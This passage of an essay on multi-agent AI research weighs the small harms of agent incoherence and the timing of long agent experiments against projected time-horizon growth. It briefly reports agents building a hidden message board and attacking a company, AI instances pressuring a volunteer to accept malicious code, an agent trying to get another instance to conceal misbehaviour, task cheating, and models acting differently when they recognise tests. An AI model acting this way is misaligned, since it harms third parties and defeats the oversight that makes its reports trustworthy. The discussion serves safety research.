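The known harms from incoherence are small so far. They include surplus rubber gloves and some confused customers, and the most serious may be Luna's handling of a dismissal. The gravest multi-agent incidents of the past year did not result from incoherence. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three of them. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board and attacked Hugging Face. Instances of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during another security test, and one pressured a volunteer to accept malicious code. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different Claude agents.

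None of these looks like a loss of coherence. OpenAI cleared the message board once without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Agents that keep losing track of their goals would be much worse at this. Making agents more coherent could therefore increase the risk of deliberate harm while it reduces the risk of accidents.

This is a good reason not to put incoherence at the top of a list of AI risks, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because investigators look into an attack on a company but usually not into a false delivery date. Small lapses could add up to considerable harm without causing an incident that anyone writes about.

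### Would companies solve this anyway?

An agent that forgets its orders loses money for its owner, so companies have a strong commercial reason to make agents coherent. They also have far more money and data than safety researchers, who on this view can add little. Project Vend supports the argument. Anthropic and Andon Labs found the main faults in its agent-run shop and gave the agent better tools and procedures, and within months the shop had mostly stopped losing money.

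But a firm does not necessarily pay for the losses its agents' mistakes cause others. Suppose a forgotten promise costs the bakery $20 in lost sales and costs the shop and the café $40 between them, and preventing it would cost the bakery $30. Prevention would save the three businesses $60 in total, but the bakery would spend $30 to save only $20 of its own, so it has no reason to pay. A contract that charged it for missed deliveries would change that. The reply is therefore weakest for regular partners with good contracts, and strongest for brief dealings between strangers and for errors that pass through so many agents that nobody can trace them.

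The law may not fill the gap. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable, and that courts have given little guidance on what people should expect from agents. When several agents contribute to a harm, it can also be unclear how to divide the responsibility. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) has a separate chapter on agents under "singular governance". An organisation in charge of all the agents bears more of the consequences of their failures and can change all of them.

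Others have made the general version of this reply in print. Hammond and colleagues argue that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, which private companies will do too little about if left alone. Anderson also thinks that AI companies underestimate correlated failures, though Anderson worries more about misaligned agents than forgetful ones. Both works come from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists to promote this kind of research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents, but it too concludes that nothing suggests these coordination failures will go away on their own.

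Hammond and colleagues also accept part of the objection. They expect companies to build communication protocols, which make agents more useful and so bring in revenue, but to provide too few tools for monitoring and reporting incidents. None of these works defends the stronger claim that safety researchers add little, which is an inference from companies' incentives.

Companies' published accounts of their tests fit the reply better than the objection. Anderson finds that Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in the system cards AI companies publish with their models, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's own experiments used only Claude models. Companies may hesitate to test their agents against a competitor's because they would have to share commercially sensitive information. Outside researchers can rent models from several companies, put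 them in the same market, and delete a promise from one agent's memory to see what the others do.

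## Waiting for more capable models

A researcher who wants to know whether a fishing quota can last 300 rounds could work on something else until agents can stay coherent for that long. People with large calculations to run used to face a similar choice, because computers were improving so quickly that a calculation started later on a faster machine might finish sooner. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when the delay is worthwhile. The paper is partly a joke, but its arithmetic is sound.

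### The arithmetic of delay

Gottbrath and colleagues assume that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Take a job that needs T months on today's machine. If its owner waits s months, the new machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the job finishes at

F(s) = s + T·2^(−s/18)

months from now. Waiting makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The slope is

F′(s) = 1 − T·(ln 2/18)·2^(−s/18),

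which only rises as s grows. Waiting can therefore help only if the slope is negative at s = 0, and that requires

T > 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

A job that would take less than 26 months if started now should start at once. For a longer job of T months, the total time is shortest after a wait of 26 × ln(T/26) months, and the work itself then always takes 26 months. A job of 41.2 months, for example, is best started after a year, and will then finish about three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

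If agents simply got twice as fast every four months, the threshold would be 4/ln 2, or about six months. But experiments with agents don't take that long. The longest of the simulated towns ran for 16 days. The reason to wait is that a slow computer still finishes its job, whereas an agent that derails usually doesn't. So the useful question is when agents will be able to get through a run of the planned length. If d is the time in which the time horizon doubles,

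wait = d × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

Going from a horizon of one hour to a target of 160 hours, roughly a month of human work, takes 7.3 doublings. That is 29 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 51 months if it doubles every seven. If the horizon were also a half-life h, ten agents would need another 3.3 doublings to match one agent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in early 2025, so part of that wait is already over. How much is left depends on how one reads the more recent figures. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) put the horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. These are the waits for a 160-hour horizon, in months from each model's date:

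| Starting point | One agent, 4-month doubling | One agent, 7-month doubling | Ten agents, 4-month doubling | Ten agents, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (early 2025) | 29 | 51 | 43 | 75 |
| 11.3 hours (June 2026) | 15 | 27 | 29 | 50 |
| 71 hours (June 2026) | 5 | 8 | 18 | 31 |
| Over 270 hours (June 2026) | none | none | at most 10 | at most 18 |

On METR's standard method, a single agent would reach the target between autumn 2027 and autumn 2028. But METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as robust. Even the 11.3 hours has an interval from 5 to 40, which by itself means the wait at the faster pace could be anywhere from 8 to 20 months. Cotra guessed in March that agents would pass 100 hours on this kind of software task by the end of 2026. If so, a single agent would then need less than three more months to reach the target at the faster pace.

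### What the sum takes for granted

The biggest assumption is that the length of a task can stand in for the length of a run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading, since agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon isn't a half-life either. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an even chance of derailing, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore seem to come from tasks it can't do, and an experiment made of simple moves might be feasible long before the table suggests.

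METR also says that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because the work splits easily. Cotra suspects that many very long projects can be split up too, and that agents able to do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up and keeping good records. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a project cleanly is hard. It would work even less well for a simulated society. A fresh agent can take over a software module from its specification, but an agent that takes over a fisher's role in round 200 also needs to know whom its predecessor trusted and why.

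Another doubtful assumption in the formula is that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get harder for models as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty increases steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nearly half of the doublings between GPT-4's horizon of 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes fell in the easier range, but all the doublings in the table are outside it.

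Progress didn't slow once models left the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 were both past it, and the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between them, doubling every 3.7 months. Two models with wide error margins are thin evidence, but they don't suggest a slower pace. The doubling time is also fairly insensitive to errors in estimates of how long people take on the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. A shift of that size adds or removes 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

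Data from real work may require a larger correction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If a simulated town is as messy as a research job, a factor of 33 would add five doublings to the wait, or 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Some of the gap may come from tasks that no model can do, and that part would be unrelated to coherence.

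The calculation also assumes that all the agents run on the newest model, but a few older models would not lengthen the wait much. If one agent in ten runs on an old model with a quarter of the half-life, the group's derailment rate rises by 30%, which adds only six weeks at the faster pace. If the old model has a tenth of the half-life, the wait grows by nearly four months.

The trend in time horizons also may not last. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the delay calculation for scientific computing, points out that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point, and the same is true of this trend. If time horizons doubled every four months for one more year and then every seven months, the wait starting from 11.3 hours would be 18 months instead of 15, which is tolerable. A researcher who has postponed a project until agents are good enough has a bigger problem if progress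 stops just short of that point.

### What waiting saves

Suppose that one derailment ruins a run, and that ten agents each have a half-life equal to the planned length of the run. Each agent has an even chance of getting through, so the whole group has a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰, and it takes 1,024 attempts on average to get one clean run. In general, for N agents in a run of length L, the expected number of attempts is

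2^(NL/h).

Doubling h halves the exponent, so every doubling takes the square root of the number of attempts. To see what this does to a budget, use the $810 in fees that Andon Labs calculates for a year-long vending run of GPT-6 Astra as the price of one agent, which makes each attempt $8,100:

| Half-life of each agent | Wait at 4-month doubling | Attempts per clean run | Cost per clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
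| 1 × run length | 0 months | 1,024 | $8.3 million |
| 2 × run length | 4 months | 32 | $259,000 |
| 4 × run length | 8 months | 5.7 | $46,000 |
| 8 × run length | 12 months | 2.4 | $19,000 |
| 16 × run length | 16 months | 1.5 | $12,000 |

Waiting four months saves about $8 million, and waiting another four saves $213,000. The next two four-month waits save $27,000 and $7,000. If each month of delay costs the project $10,000 in salaries and lost usefulness, the researcher should start after eight months, although nearly five out of six runs will still derail. With a doubling every seven months, the best wait is 14 months. So even if a long experiment is hopeless now, researchers shouldn't necessarily wait until agents can do it reliably.

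The table favors waiting in one respect, because it treats a derailed run as worthless even if most of the group stayed coherent. It also leaves out price changes and the chance that another research team will have done the experiment by then. But it shows why an expensive long run on a model that is about to be replaced can be a poor use of money. *Simulations* similarly criticizes attempts to run the largest or longest simulation yet, because their records are soon broken and they usually have little scientific impact.

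Later models could also do much of the labour. A team may spend months reading transcripts by hand to find where each agent went wrong, when next year's model could do it in an afternoon. Current models are less helpful in deciding what to measure. Newsroom America reports on tests in which METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An experimenter can reasonably wait for a later model to sort 10,000 messages, but shouldn't count on it to decide which messages would be evidence of betrayal.

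### What waiting costs

Unlike the discovery of a prime number, advice about the agents companies are using now loses value if it comes late. Suppose companies keep the present generation of agents for 18 months, and a study of how those agents respond to broken promises takes six. If researchers start now, companies can use the results for a year. If researchers wait nine months for better models and then need only three months for the study, companies can use the results for six months, and the results may not apply to the old agents at all.

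In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considers the same trade-off for work on threats to humanity's survival. The case for delay is that people can't see distant problems clearly, which Ord calls nearsightedness, so they may work on the wrong problem or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have had later. Work is worth more when done early if it changes the direction of a field, builds lasting skills, brings in more people, or has many stages that must follow one another.

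Ord had decades in mind, so his figure of a tenth shouldn't be applied to a delay of 15 months. But the distinction is useful. A 500-round run on this year's model is the specific kind of work that suffers most from nearsightedness. Learning to tell a derailment from a defection will remain useful whichever models researchers use. Finding that a popular experiment mostly measures arithmetic, as some early fishery results did, can save other groups from repeating it.

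Ord is least sure of the argument about stages, and the business examples Ord knows of involve a couple of years at most. But a couple of years is the whole wait for suitable agents. Suppose that building a simulated society takes four months, finding the loopholes in its rules takes another four, and agreeing on how to classify its failures takes four more. Better models may speed up each stage, but no stage can start until the one it depends on is done. If suitable agents are 15 months away, a group that starts now will be ready three months before they arrive, while a group that waits for them will be ready a year after.

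Waiting makes some work impossible, because companies withdraw older models. When METR moved to its current set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version, partly because some of the others were no longer available. For the oldest models, it had to keep the old figures. METR did test two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before OpenAI retired them. Cooperation researchers can also test models before they are retired, and this takes little effort, since a few dozen short games are enough for a rough baseline.

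### When agents recognise the test

More capable agents may be easier to keep on task but harder to observe behaving naturally. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about its test environment. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 also showed signs of recognising their vending-machine tests. These cases show that recent models do recognise tests, but not how fast this is becoming more common.

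It could distort an experiment in either direction. An agent that thinks a researcher is watching may keep promises it would otherwise break, while an agent that thinks nobody can be hurt may break promises it would otherwise keep. Suppose that agents cooperate 60% of the time when they take a situation as real and always when they recognise a test. If they recognise 10% of tests, the measured cooperation rate is

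0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%.

If a later model recognises 70% of tests, the measured cooperation rate rises to 88%, although the model's behaviour in real situations hasn't changed. The researcher would report that more coherent models cooperate more.

Reading the agents' reasoning helps only if it is honest and available. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, including an attempt to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these faults were easy to see. It says it might worry more about a future model with far fewer of them, because that model may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks testing before release cannot settle this, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems. Most cooperation researchers have much less access than METR had.

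Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. This considerably weakens the case for waiting to study dispositions. On some questions, a 2026 model that often loses track of long games but usually takes short ones at face value may provide better evidence than a 2028 model that never loses track but treats every game as a possible experiment.

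### Work that can start now

In the meantime, the most useful work is to build environments and run the same small set of tests on every important new model. METR runs each of its tasks six times per model, which should take about a day, but software failures and checks for cheating stretch this to a week or two. Even METR skips some releases, so a cooperation group with fewer staff should keep its set small. It should also run each test many times, because the margin of error on a 50% cooperation rate is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 runs and about 10 with 100.

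The set might include a lake with the quota in view and the same lake after a summary has left the quota out. A third version could let one agent help another without giving anything up. Researchers should publish the design but keep some of the scenarios private, because a model can't recall a test that was never in its training data. They also have to keep the software constant, or run several models on both versions when they change it. When METR replaced its testing software, it tried five models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes. Without that comparison, METR might have attributed the effect of its new software to the models.

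Researchers can also use repeated short tests to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose the planned experiment has ten agents and 500 rounds, and the budget allows about six attempts per clean run. Each agent then needs a half-life of about 2,000 rounds. At a constant rate of failure, an agent with that half-life derails in 1.7% of 50-round games, so a researcher could run 200 such games with each new model and start the long experiment once the agent derails in no more than three or four. If agents fail most often at the beginning of a run, this rule will delay the experiment too long. If they fail more as their notes pile up, it will start the experiment too soon. A few 200-round games would show whether the failure rate changes in either of these ways.
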